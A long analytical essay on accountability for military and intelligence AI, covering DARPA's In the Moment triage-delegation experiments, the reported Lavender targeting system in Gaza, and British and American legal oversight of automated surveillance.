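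They applied the idea retrospectively to three operations: Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment; NotPetya, Russian malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure. For each, they asked whether public evidence identified the state, the unit that deployed the weapon and the commander who authorised it, and whether any legislature had reviewed the decision. The evidence about the state ranged from weak to strong. The public record did not establish the responsible commander in any of the cases, and they found no legislative review.

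This is useful evidence that governments can authorise such operations without outside scrutiny, but it is a weak test of the proposed remedy. Three well-known cases do not show how common the problem is or what a committee would have done with a notification. Stuxnet and NotPetya also spread by following instructions that people had written, so we can learn little from them about machines that choose their own goals. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no direct test of their enforcement mechanism.

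They also compared oversight committees in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. At most one could lawfully receive such a notification today. The laws that give these committees access to secret material often also bar them from information about particular ongoing operations. A legislature that wanted to supervise Sparrow's aircraft might therefore have to change its own rules first.

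### Responsibility as an answer to someone

Elke Schwarz doubts that better rules of this kind address the moral problem. In her essay for Ethics & International Affairs, she observes that the literature on the responsibility gap is huge, but attention keeps returning to how engineers can design "responsible AI" and satisfy legal requirements. Using a weapon that meets those requirements can still be wrong.

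Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin roots meaning to pledge something in return. On this account, responsibility is a relation between people, and those who use force must answer to those it affects and see them as human beings rather than data points. An army that asks only whether its weapon is lawful treats responsibility as a property of the weapon.

Her account fits well with Sparrow's point about the relatives, although the origin of a word cannot settle what we owe to people we kill. The relatives want an answer from someone, and they would not get one from a certificate showing that the aircraft passed its legal review. Her account also explains why sacking the operator might not satisfy them.

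Her account is less helpful to an official deciding whether to buy a particular system next year. The law also does more for the relatives than she suggests, because a trial or compensation claim is one of the few ways they can force a government to answer them.

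## DARPA's triage experiments on when medics will delegate

It is fairer to hold a commander responsible for a machine's decision if the machine decides as she would have. DARPA, the Pentagon agency behind ASIMOV, has been testing the related idea that people will more readily hand over hard decisions to software that matches their priorities. The programme, called In the Moment, began with medical triage, which means choosing which casualties to treat first. The scenarios involve life-and-death choices, though not targeting, because some casualties will die waiting when there are too few medics or helicopters.

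In its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA asked for algorithms that could make triage decisions with the human off the loop, and excluded projects that would need a person to make the difficult choices. It defined a difficult decision as one where trusted experts often disagree, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values complicate the choice. It defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate such a decision to an algorithm.

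This definition makes trust fairly easy to measure, because researchers can ask people whom they would delegate to. It does not cover whether people should delegate to the algorithm. Matt Turek, who managed the programme when DARPA launched it, explains in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024) that engineers often base trust in autonomous systems on technical performance such as error rates, whereas ITM looks at human characteristics such as risk tolerance, rule following and values.

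### Why DARPA wanted to match individual experts

DARPA's first reason is that AI systems are usually tested against answers that people agree are correct, and experienced medics do not agree about hard triage cases. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) borrows a solution from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends. Researchers there check whether the software's outline falls within the range of outlines that radiologists drew.

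The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it looks because an organ has an edge that they are all trying to find. A line that agrees with many of theirs is therefore probably close to the truth. Medics who disagree about whether to treat a friend before a stranger aren't making small errors in estimating a correct answer. If the software's decisions fall within the medics' range, we learn that some respected medic would have decided the same way. That is a reasonable minimum standard, but in the programme's second phase the software was meant to match a single person, who could be at the edge of the range. DARPA assumed that this person would belong to, or resemble, an already trusted group of perhaps three to five people.

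The second reason is that values fixed in advance may not suit the next operation. A carmaker can build one attitude to risk into a self-driving car because the rules of the road rarely change. But a commander's intentions change from one mission to another, so DARPA wanted software that people could adjust without rebuilding it.

The third reason, and the best, concerns responsibility. DARPA imagined a colonel, trained as a trauma surgeon, who runs a combat hospital. She would probably have to answer for every decision made there, including those made by software, so she would need software that decides as she would. Sparrow worried that a commander might take the blame for choices that were not really hers, and a close match would reduce that unfairness. But the match has to hold in the cases nobody thought to ask her about, which are also the most likely to lead to an inquiry.

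DARPA also imagined soldiers with little medical training using software modelled on a group of experts. This would be valuable, but it is hard to reconcile with building trust through similarity. If people prefer software that decides as they do, a novice may prefer software that makes the same mistakes she does.

### How the software copies a medic's priorities

The researchers describe each medic by a few "attributes", which are tendencies that show up in hard choices. The first triage dataset, described by Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, contains 62 written scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, the tendency to favour patients with more moral merit. A later experiment by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used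 four:

- **Merit focus:** how far a medic gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far she gives priority to patients close to her own military unit.
- **Personal safety:** how far she puts her own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
- **Search or stay:** how far she prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones she has found.

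Kitware, one of the companies that built the software, published its method in Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*. They tested it on everyday moral questions and on ratings of chatbot answers, and Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the same approach for triage. It works roughly as follows:

1. **Measure the person.** A medic answers a series of forced-choice questions, each written to reveal one attribute. Her answers become a profile, with a value between 0 and 1 for each attribute.
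2. **Rate the options.** A language model reads a new scenario, a definition of one attribute and five similar examples with their ratings. It writes down its reasoning, then rates every option on that attribute from 0 to 1. It repeats this for each attribute.
3. **Choose the nearest option.** A simple formula calculates how far each option is from the medic's profile and picks the closest.

The language model rates the options, and a calculation based on those ratings chooses the patient, so a reviewer can see which rating led to which decision. This makes the system easier to inspect than a model that only gives an answer, though the reviewer still has to trust the ratings or check them herself.

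Suppose a driver from another unit has crashed through carelessness and is badly hurt. A soldier from the medic's own unit was less seriously injured while pulling the driver out. This example uses invented numbers and only two attributes. Medic A has a merit focus of 0.3 and an affiliation focus of 0.8, while Medic B has a merit focus of 0.2 and an affiliation focus of 0.3.

| Option | Merit rating | Affiliation rating | Distance from Medic A | Distance from Medic B |
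|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the driver first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Treat the rescuer first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The distance between Medic A and the rescuer is √((0.9 − 0.3)² + (0.9 − 0.8)²), or about 0.61. The rescuer is the closer option, so her software picks him for treatment first. Medic B's software picks the driver first.

Neither calculation includes how badly the two men are hurt. If the driver's injury went from serious to nearly fatal, Medic A's software would not change its decision unless the language model changed its ratings for merit or affiliation. A designer could add medical urgency as another attribute, or as a rule that comes before the others. The basic formula treats a gap of 0.1 in merit as equal in importance to a gap of 0.1 in affiliation. Adams and colleagues point out that other formulas could weight the attributes differently. Someone would then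 have to choose the weights, just as someone had to fill in the damage table for Arkin's governor.

The software follows its settings fairly well. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the best model picked the option matching the requested setting 83 per cent of the time for high settings and 86 per cent for low ones, compared with about 50 per cent when it had no setting. A system that ignores the setting should score near 50 per cent, because the same answer is right for "high" and wrong for "low". But the scenarios' options were written to make the right label obvious. The scores measure whether the software does what its settings ask, so software with a high score could still make bad medical decisions.

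### What the medics chose

The early trials were discouraging. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, used two attributes, the number of lives saved and the survivors' quality of life. They represented each person's answers as a spread rather than an average, to distinguish a medic who always takes the middle course from one who swings between extremes, and compared that spread with the software's. In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, the similarity between person and software did not significantly predict trust.

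The researchers blamed the measurements, with some justification. They had estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but had asked only about 12 per attribute. For the next study they rewrote the scenarios, showed participants a score for the severity of each injury, and changed how they built the profiles. Similarity now predicted trust for lives saved but not for quality of life. They then developed a new way of scoring the attributes. When they applied it to the same data, similarity predicted trust for both.

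Each of these changes is sensible, but when researchers keep revising their measurements until they find an effect, that effect can result partly from the revisions themselves, so the finding needed to be tested on new data.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military participants from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Of these, 52 were combat medics, and most of the others were nurses, physician assistants or emergency technicians. Their analysis covers 64 people. Each participant first answered questions that measured the four attributes. Participants then saw decisions by software tuned to match their profile as closely as possible, by software tuned to differ from it as much as possible, and by an untuned baseline, and rated how much they trusted each one.

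Participants tended to trust the software more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers varied one attribute at a time and 0.23 when they varied several together. Both results are unlikely to be due to chance.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, and 0.22 is small. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so similarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. If you took two of these ratings at random and guessed that the one with the better match also showed more trust, you would be right about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss, assuming the data follow the usual bell-shaped pattern. Most of the variation came from other factors, perhaps how trusting the participant was in general or how sensible the decisions looked.

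DARPA set preliminary targets in its call for proposals of 0.3 for the first phase and 0.5 for the second. The result of 0.22 falls short of both, though the comparison is rough because DARPA planned to use a slightly different statistic.

The other main result sounds much stronger. Participants who had to choose between the tuned software and the baseline chose the tuned software 85 per cent of the time, which matches DARPA's target for the second phase. The two results are compatible, because a direct choice removes the variation in ratings that arises when some people give high marks more freely than others. A choice also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, so if nearly everyone found the tuned software a little better, the percentage would be high and the correlation could still be low.

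The 85 per cent is less clear as evidence about delegation, because the medics had to choose between two programs, and a medic who prefers one may still want to make the decision herself. DARPA's original design included a human triage professional as a comparison, but McVay and colleagues report only the choice between the two kinds of software. Their result therefore doesn't show whether medics would delegate to the tuned software if a competent colleague were available.

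DARPA's call sets a target of 85 per cent, up from 60, for the share of choices in which professionals prefer the tuned software to the baseline. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes these figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. That overstates the target, because the software could reach 85 per cent without anyone delegating a real decision to it.

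Participants in this research also often don't know that they are judging a machine. DARPA's design, which Cohn and colleagues followed, hides whether software or a person made each set of decisions. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, used the same methods in trials in October 2025. Its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how medics reviewed the choices of a supposed lead medic and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl had published no findings when it described the trials in March 2026.

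Hiding the source is good practice when testing whether similar priorities matter, because it keeps people's general feelings about AI from affecting the result. But medics in the field would know they were handing a patient to software. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, including medical and military ones, and another in which people were more willing to delegate to AI because it has no motives of its own. Either effect could easily outweigh a correlation of 0.22.

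McVay and colleagues found that the questionnaires predicted behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which participants treated and evacuated casualties. This makes it more plausible that the profiles describe something real about a medic. But no lives depended on the exercise, and a profile measured in calm conditions might not describe the same medic after twenty hours in a firefight.

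### The move to cyber defence

DARPA originally planned for the second phase to continue with triage, but in mass-casualty events. According to Kitware, the second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cyber defence and focuses on delegation with the human off the loop. The software must also balance several attributes at once, and Kitware has added a step that predicts which of them matter in a given case.

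The conflicting values in cyber defence are confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it accurate) and availability (keeping systems running). If an intruder gets into a field hospital's network, disconnecting the server protects the patients' records but may stop the surgeons from reading them. Kitware says it is testing autonomous agents in simulated networks, but does not report in either of its accounts whether people were willing to delegate to the agents.

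The case for removing the human is stronger in cyber defence than in most triage. Smith and colleagues argue that such systems are urgently needed where decisions must be made within seconds and human oversight would cause unacceptable delay, and a network attack can move that fast. Feedback is also better in cyber defence, because defenders can often find out later whether the intruder took the data. They could therefore judge the software partly by its results and rely less on whether it resembles its owner.

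But a network affects many people who never filled in a questionnaire. If the software copies an administrator who cares more about secrecy than about keeping systems running, the hospital's patients bear the consequences.

### When the medic is wrong

The programme's central inference is that if software decides as a trusted expert would, the expert can appropriately trust it. This holds only if the expert is right, or at least makes a choice that others should accept. The experiments cannot establish either, because they compare the software only with the person judging it.

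The clearest reason for concern comes from Smith and colleagues, who showed simulated triage decisions to 263 civilians with no medical or triage training. These participants also trusted the AI more when it agreed with them, with 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating. They seem to have judged the AI's competence by their own opinions, though their lack of training gave them no good reason to do so. Explanations from the AI had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with it. This pilot study suggests that explanations may make people more comfortable with errors they share with a machine instead of helping them catch its errors.

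Experts are in a better position because their opinions draw on knowledge. If a good surgeon finds that software usually agrees with her, she has some evidence that it is competent. That evidence is weakest on matters of value, where her training gives her less authority, and the attributes mostly measure these.

Cohn and colleagues remove the distinction by defining an AI's trustworthiness as its alignment score, the similarity between its decisions and the user's. By that measure, software that perfectly copied a negligent medic's decisions would be perfectly trustworthy to her. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the aim better, as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The published experiments measure people's willingness to trust the AI, but not whether that trust would be foolish.

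The attributes for merit and affiliation can conflict with Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded and sick soldiers on both sides and allows only urgent medical reasons to set the order of treatment. The United States is a party to the convention. A medic breaks this rule if she treats a lightly wounded friend before a badly wounded stranger because the friend serves in her unit. Software that copied her choices would also break it, and could do so in every hospital that installed her profile.

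*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which changing one setting reverses the order of treatment. A car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. The untuned model selects the thief for treatment first because of his injuries. With the moral desert setting on high, it selects the other person first because he has more "moral merit". The two are apparently civilians, so Article 12 would not apply to them directly, but the second decision would be unlawful if they were wounded soldiers.

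The conflict is less certain when the injuries are equally urgent. Dstl describes the affiliation attribute as a choice between patients with comparable injuries. Medical urgency then gives no basis for deciding whom to treat first. A strict reading of the treaty would still exclude the patient's unit as a reason, and a medic could toss a coin or start with the nearest casualty instead. A lawyer might reply that using the unit to break a tie harms nobody's medical claim. But the definition used by McVay and colleagues isn't limited to comparable injuries, and their questionnaire measures how far people favour their own unit without implying that they should.

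DARPA (2023) assigned legal and ethical advice to a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, and according to the call for proposals, the software would receive documents on policy and rules of engagement. One solution would be for the software to apply the law first, removing every option that put a less urgent patient ahead of a more urgent one, and then use the medic's profile to choose among the rest. This would resemble Arkin's governor. Merit and affiliation would then have very little effect on the choice.

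Untuned language models may already be closer to the treaty than people are. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), 12 models read about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had harmed their own health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly. The models rated that patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did (an average of 4.43 out of 5, against 4.42 for people). Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually preferred a random choice and called it unfair to decide based on behaviour. A high merit setting would make a model more willing to base treatment decisions on blame. This would make it more like a typical person and might well earn it more trust.

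### Separating trust from trustworthiness

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate should weigh how closely an agent shares their values against how accurate it is and what actions it can take. Trusting an agent with every problem would require almost identical values, but for a particular kind of problem, it can be best to delegate to an agent with considerably different values if it is more accurate or can do more. A medic might reasonably prefer software that gives less weight to her unit's welfare than she does but is much better at spotting internal bleeding.

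To find out whether medics delegate for good reasons, researchers would have to vary a program's agreement with the medic separately from the quality of its care. They could build two programs that share the medic's priorities and two that don't, with one program in each pair giving good care and the other giving poor care. Kitware already generates simulated patients with realistic injuries and vital signs, so the researchers could define good care partly by how many of those patients survive. A separate panel that had never seen the medic's profile could check whether each program obeyed the rule on medical urgency.

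The informative comparison is between the program that agrees with the medic but treats patients badly and the one that disagrees with her but treats them well. If medics mostly choose the first, tuning software to its user produces trust without making the software any more trustworthy. If they choose the second, they are responding to the quality of care, and DARPA's approach looks much safer. Medics should know they are dealing with software and be able to keep the decision for themselves. They should also see enough cases to notice a poor program's mistakes, since nobody can be expected to detect bad care from a few well-worded decisions.

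The researchers could next test whether the way software presents its answers distorts the result. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) found that people intended to delegate more when an answer came with a graph they could inspect, but how well their delegation matched their trust did not reliably improve. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI may need to detect when people rely on it too much and push back. A triage program built on that principle would sometimes have to lower its own delegation score, the number DARPA asked its contractors to raise.

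Simulated survival could show only whether the medical part of a triage decision was right. If two patients are equally likely to live and only one can go on the helicopter, no outcome will show which choice was right. Researchers could still ask medics whether they stand by the software's decision a week later, and whether they could defend it to the patient who was left behind.

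## Lavender and automated surveillance as judgements about people

Intelligence agencies use software that ranks people by how dangerous they seem, much as a triage program ranks people by how soon someone should help them. The score is meant to estimate a fact, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group. But if nobody reviews his case before acting on the score, it also determines what happens to him.

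The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Most of what outsiders know about how officers used it comes from *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call. It relies on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The military disputes much of what they said.

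### How Lavender scored people

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) reconstructs the probable method from a lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and from a 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel:

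1. **Label the known militants.** Analysts give the software surveillance data on people they already believe belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. **Find what they have in common.** Sariel's examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.
3. **Score everyone else.** The more of these features a person has, the higher the rating.
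4. **Set a threshold.** Officers choose the rating above which a person becomes a potential target.

Engineers call this "positive unlabeled learning", because only the suspects in the training data are labelled. Nobody has confirmed that the other people are civilians. A civil defence worker may have calling patterns like a militant's, and the software has no labelled civil defence workers to learn the difference from. Some of Sariel's features are also poor evidence in wartime. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. If Lavender counted changes of address, obeying that order could have raised a person's score. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether it did count them.

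The officers said that before the war the army attacked only senior commanders in their homes, and that checking each one took a long time. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* cites the Guardian's sources as saying that several people discussed each target and a legal adviser approved it. After 7 October the army reportedly made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, although it did not know who most of the junior members were.

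About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. The list held 37,000 people at its peak. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to confirm from a voice that the target was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human". A separate program called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked man seemed to have arrived home.

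One source said officers could bomb a junior suspect's house even if they expected to kill 15 civilians, and another put the limit at 20. The army several times approved strikes on senior commanders that were expected to kill more than 100 civilians. An American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said the limit in that campaign was usually zero when the target was a low-level commander, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of US Central Command.

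### The military's denial and later evidence

The Israeli military (IDF) told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and did not contain a list of people approved for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its rules require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to weigh the military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

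The part of the denial about prediction is hard to believe. In the Unit 8200 lecture, eight months before the war, the speaker described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch thinks this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and it confirmed that the military has a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does.

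The account of how officers used the scores is less certain. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used these tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them. The Guardian published the same six officers' accounts, but it got them from +972 (Fortune, 2024), so its report is not independent confirmation. The officers also disagree. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, about when others said the army began accepting Lavender's list automatically.

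The casualty allowance is better supported. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but maintained that it had followed the law. According to Washington Post reporting carried by the NZ Herald, the military also says that an officer must sign off every recommendation and that the tools have reduced civilian harm.

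An officer's signature can't establish which account is right, because the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name also signed off. Investigators would need the system's logs to find out how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one.

### What a 10 per cent error rate means

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. If the staff found that error rate by checking a sample of 300 names, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

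An average error rate also hides the rise in errors that presumably follows when officers lower the threshold, since the people they add have lower scores and are less likely to be militants. For example, the 20,000 people with the highest scores might include 1,000 errors, a rate of 5 per cent, while the next 17,000 include 2,700, a rate of 16 per cent. The overall rate would still be 10 per cent.

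"90 per cent accurate" can also describe a far worse system. If Gaza had 30,000 militants, and the software classified 90 per cent of militants and 90 per cent of civilians correctly, it would mark 27,000 militants and 227,000 civilians. Only about one marked person in nine would be a militant. The officers described a much better system, in which nine out of ten marked people had links to Hamas. On those figures, Lavender wrongly marked fewer than two civilians in every thousand. That is a low error rate, but it still amounts to thousands of people when the software scores a whole population.

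The 10 per cent error rate may be too low because it depends on what the staff counted as correct. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. One source who worked with Lavender's data scientists said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The check may also have missed errors that arose later. One officer said that most mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home.

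The casualty allowance makes each error worse. In 100 strikes on junior suspects, about 10 would hit the home of a man marked by mistake. If each of those strikes killed the permitted 15 bystanders, 160 people would die, including the 10 men, for no military advantage. When judging proportionality, a commander who knew the error rate should have reduced the advantage he expected from every such strike.

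A limit on civilian deaths per strike also does not limit the total. Twenty deaths for each of 37,000 targets would be 740,000 people, almost a third of Gaza's population. Nobody has suggested that the army intended or came near this total, but the rule as the officers described it would not have prevented it.

Checking everyone on the list properly would have been slow. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could get through it in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At an hour a name, 100 officers working five days a week would need more than nine weeks. Given these times, it is clear why Sariel's book describes human analysts as a "bottleneck". But slow human review also limits how many people an army can decide to kill, and the time spent on each case gives someone a chance to notice a mistake.

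### What people decided and what the software did

In the officers' account, people made all the important value judgements and software then applied them to thousands of cases.

| What people had to decide | What they reportedly chose | What the software did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a known militant | Some ministry employees as well as fighters | Searched the population for people like them |
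| What score makes someone a target | A threshold that changed, and fell when targets ran short | Added names to the list or removed them |
| Where to attack junior suspects | At home, usually at night | Sent an alert when a man seemed to be home |
| How many civilians may die with him | 15 or 20 at first, later 5, then more again | Estimated how many people were in the house |

The moving threshold is the most disturbing detail. A senior officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because commanders were shouting for more. A man could therefore become a target overnight even if neither his behaviour nor the army's information about him had changed. The law presumes that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt. It doesn't specify what probability removes that doubt, but the number of targets the air force has left cannot be relevant.

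*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, says that setting this threshold is arguably where human involvement matters most. That seems right, but it also matters who sets it. One officer told +972 that, when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord". He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that senior officers did not make decisions of this kind.

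The casualty estimates may also have been poor. The officers said software miscounted the people in each house. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and seemed to be meant for estimating civilian harm, but the population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data. If officers relied on such figures, a limit of 15 expected deaths was much less precise than it looked.

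The officers' argument for Lavender resembles Arkin's case for robots. One said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Using a machine instead of a grieving analyst may well reduce the influence of vengeance when both would examine the same man. But the army had not previously examined most of these men. Without Lavender, it might have attacked far fewer junior suspects at home. As with Arkin's robots, the additional strikes could therefore mean more civilian deaths overall, even with fewer errors per strike.

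### How British law controls surveillance

Surveillance usually does less harm than a bomb, yet the law regulates it in more detail. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a government minister must authorise a British agency's warrant to intercept someone's communications, and an independent Judicial Commissioner must approve it. *Pioneering a New National Security*, GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI ethics, lists the conditions. The interception must be necessary for a purpose such as national security or countering serious crime. It must also be proportionate, which means that no less intrusive method would work and that the need outweighs the effect on people's privacy and other rights.

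Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, a study for the research centre CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute, set out the fuller test that British judges use. Suppose an agency wants to run software over millions of phone records to find accomplices of a man who is planning a bombing. A court would ask four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right? Preventing a bombing clearly is.
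2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim? This depends on whether the software can actually find accomplices.
3. Would something less intrusive do, such as examining only the suspect's own contacts?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

Only the last question requires weighing values that have no common unit, and judges disagree about it. Some scholars therefore think the third question protects people better, because it makes officials look for alternatives. That question would have been useful in Gaza, where the officers said the army attacked men at home partly because they were easier to find there. This reason does not show that the army lacked a less harmful way to attack them.

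A warrant mainly authorises collecting data, but the judgement about a particular person may come months later. The Act also requires that selecting any bulk-intercepted material for examination be necessary and proportionate "in all the circumstances". Janjeva and colleagues take this to mean that an agency must reconsider necessity and proportionality each time, whether a person or a program examines the material.

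### Whether it is intrusion if nobody reads the data

If software scans a million people's messages and shows an analyst the messages of only ten, it is unclear whether the agency has intruded on ten people or a million. The 14 officials, police representatives and lawyers who took part in the CETaS study disagreed about this. A government lawyer thought it important that a machine can select messages without anyone becoming aware of their contents. A police lawyer started from the rule that an agency should not let a computer do anything it would forbid a person to do.

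The closest court decision concerned Ed Bridges, who complained that South Wales Police had scanned his face with live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that police had used the technology unlawfully, but it rejected his argument about proportionality. The court considered the effect on him negligible and would not multiply it by the number of other people scanned. The judges said that weighing intrusion against need was "an exercise which calls for judgement" and not a mathematical one.

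The judges were right that a thousand trivial harms do not necessarily add up to a serious one. Critics reply that this overlooks the technology's new ability to put a whole crowd under surveillance at once. People may stay away from a demonstration if anyone there can be identified, even if software deletes nearly every face within seconds. A court that considers one complainant at a time will tend to miss this deterrent effect.

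Lavender shows another weakness in treating unread data as harmless. In surveillance law, the absence of a human reader is a reason to think the intrusion is small. But in Gaza, according to the officers, the danger arose because nobody read the intelligence on most of the men before the army bombed them. So the harm depends less on whether anyone reads the data than on what the agency does with the result. Janjeva and colleagues similarly say that judging a method's proportionality requires considering the action that may follow, including action by other organisations.

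They propose a list of questions about data, results, human inspection, software design, data management and timing. One is whether the expected human inspection is feasible, given how much material people can review. For 37,000 names, it would probably not have been. They deliberately avoid producing a final score. Several participants feared that numbers would create "false confidence" in borderline cases, though one thought that percentages might help explain a case to the Judicial Commissioners.

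Earlier CETaS research found that intelligence analysts regard missing a real threat as the most serious error and tolerate more false alarms when they are under pressure. That tolerance is reasonable if a false alarm leads only to another look at someone's phone records, but dangerous if the score behind that alarm goes to people who can order a strike.

Public acceptance also matters, because the law partly depends on people's reasonable expectations of privacy. A 2024 amendment to the Act gave agencies a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no such expectation. *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) surveyed more than 3,000 adults and found strong support overall. But Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* notes that the same research found people knew little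 about what the agencies do, so this support may not extend to any particular program.

### What the agencies reserve for people

GCHQ promises in its 2021 paper that AI will support decisions rather than determine them. Software may collect information and flag what seems significant, but a human analyst reviews it before anyone acts. GCHQ makes an exception for cyber defence, where a firewall would be useless if it needed a person's approval to act. It says AI is "not yet sophisticated enough to be trusted" with independent decisions when predicting people's behaviour and motives.

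The word "yet" makes this a judgement about current reliability, which GCHQ could revise as the software improves. Someone who thinks only a person should decide whether another person is a threat would want a firmer commitment. Critics writing for about:intel objected that GCHQ seemed to put ethics ahead of an explicit human rights approach. This matters in practice because a court can enforce rights, whereas an agency can rewrite its own ethical guidance.

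In 2020, American intelligence agencies adopted a similar text, the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, from ODNI, the office that coordinates them. It commits the agencies to tempering "technological guidance" with human judgement, especially when an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights or interfere with civil liberties. According to Trajectory Magazine's *The Principles of AI*, an accompanying framework calls for human judgement and accountability "at appropriate stages".

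This leaves less to human judgement than it appears to. "Tempering" a machine's advice could mean anything from a full review to a glance, and the agencies decide at which stages it is appropriate. The emphasis on constitutional rights also offers little protection to most foreigners abroad, whom American intelligence mainly watches.

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a more specific framework. It prohibited agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff responsible for the estimates. It also prohibited intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this. The 2020 principles now also appear on an archived ODNI site, but this does not show that the agencies have withdrawn them.

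The IDF describes its tools as aids for analysts, who must check every target independently, and GCHQ describes its own approach in nearly the same terms. If the officers' account is true, such a rule did not stop the scores from deciding who was killed in the Israeli case, and the other promises could fail in the same way. To judge whether such a rule works, an outsider would need to know how much time analysts have, how often they disagree with the software and what happens to them when they do.

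### Deeks and the double black box

Agencies rarely publish such information. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House national security lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes an old secrecy problem much worse. The public cannot see most national security decisions, so democracies rely on a few insiders to check them, including agency lawyers, inspectors general and members of congressional intelligence committees. These insiders can ask an analyst why she thinks a man is a terrorist. If she says the software gave him a high score, and nobody can explain the score, the insiders cannot properly check the decision either.

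Deeks would let agencies keep using AI, but she wants to strengthen the insiders. For the riskiest uses, she has proposed a law modelled on American rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation and inform the intelligence committees.

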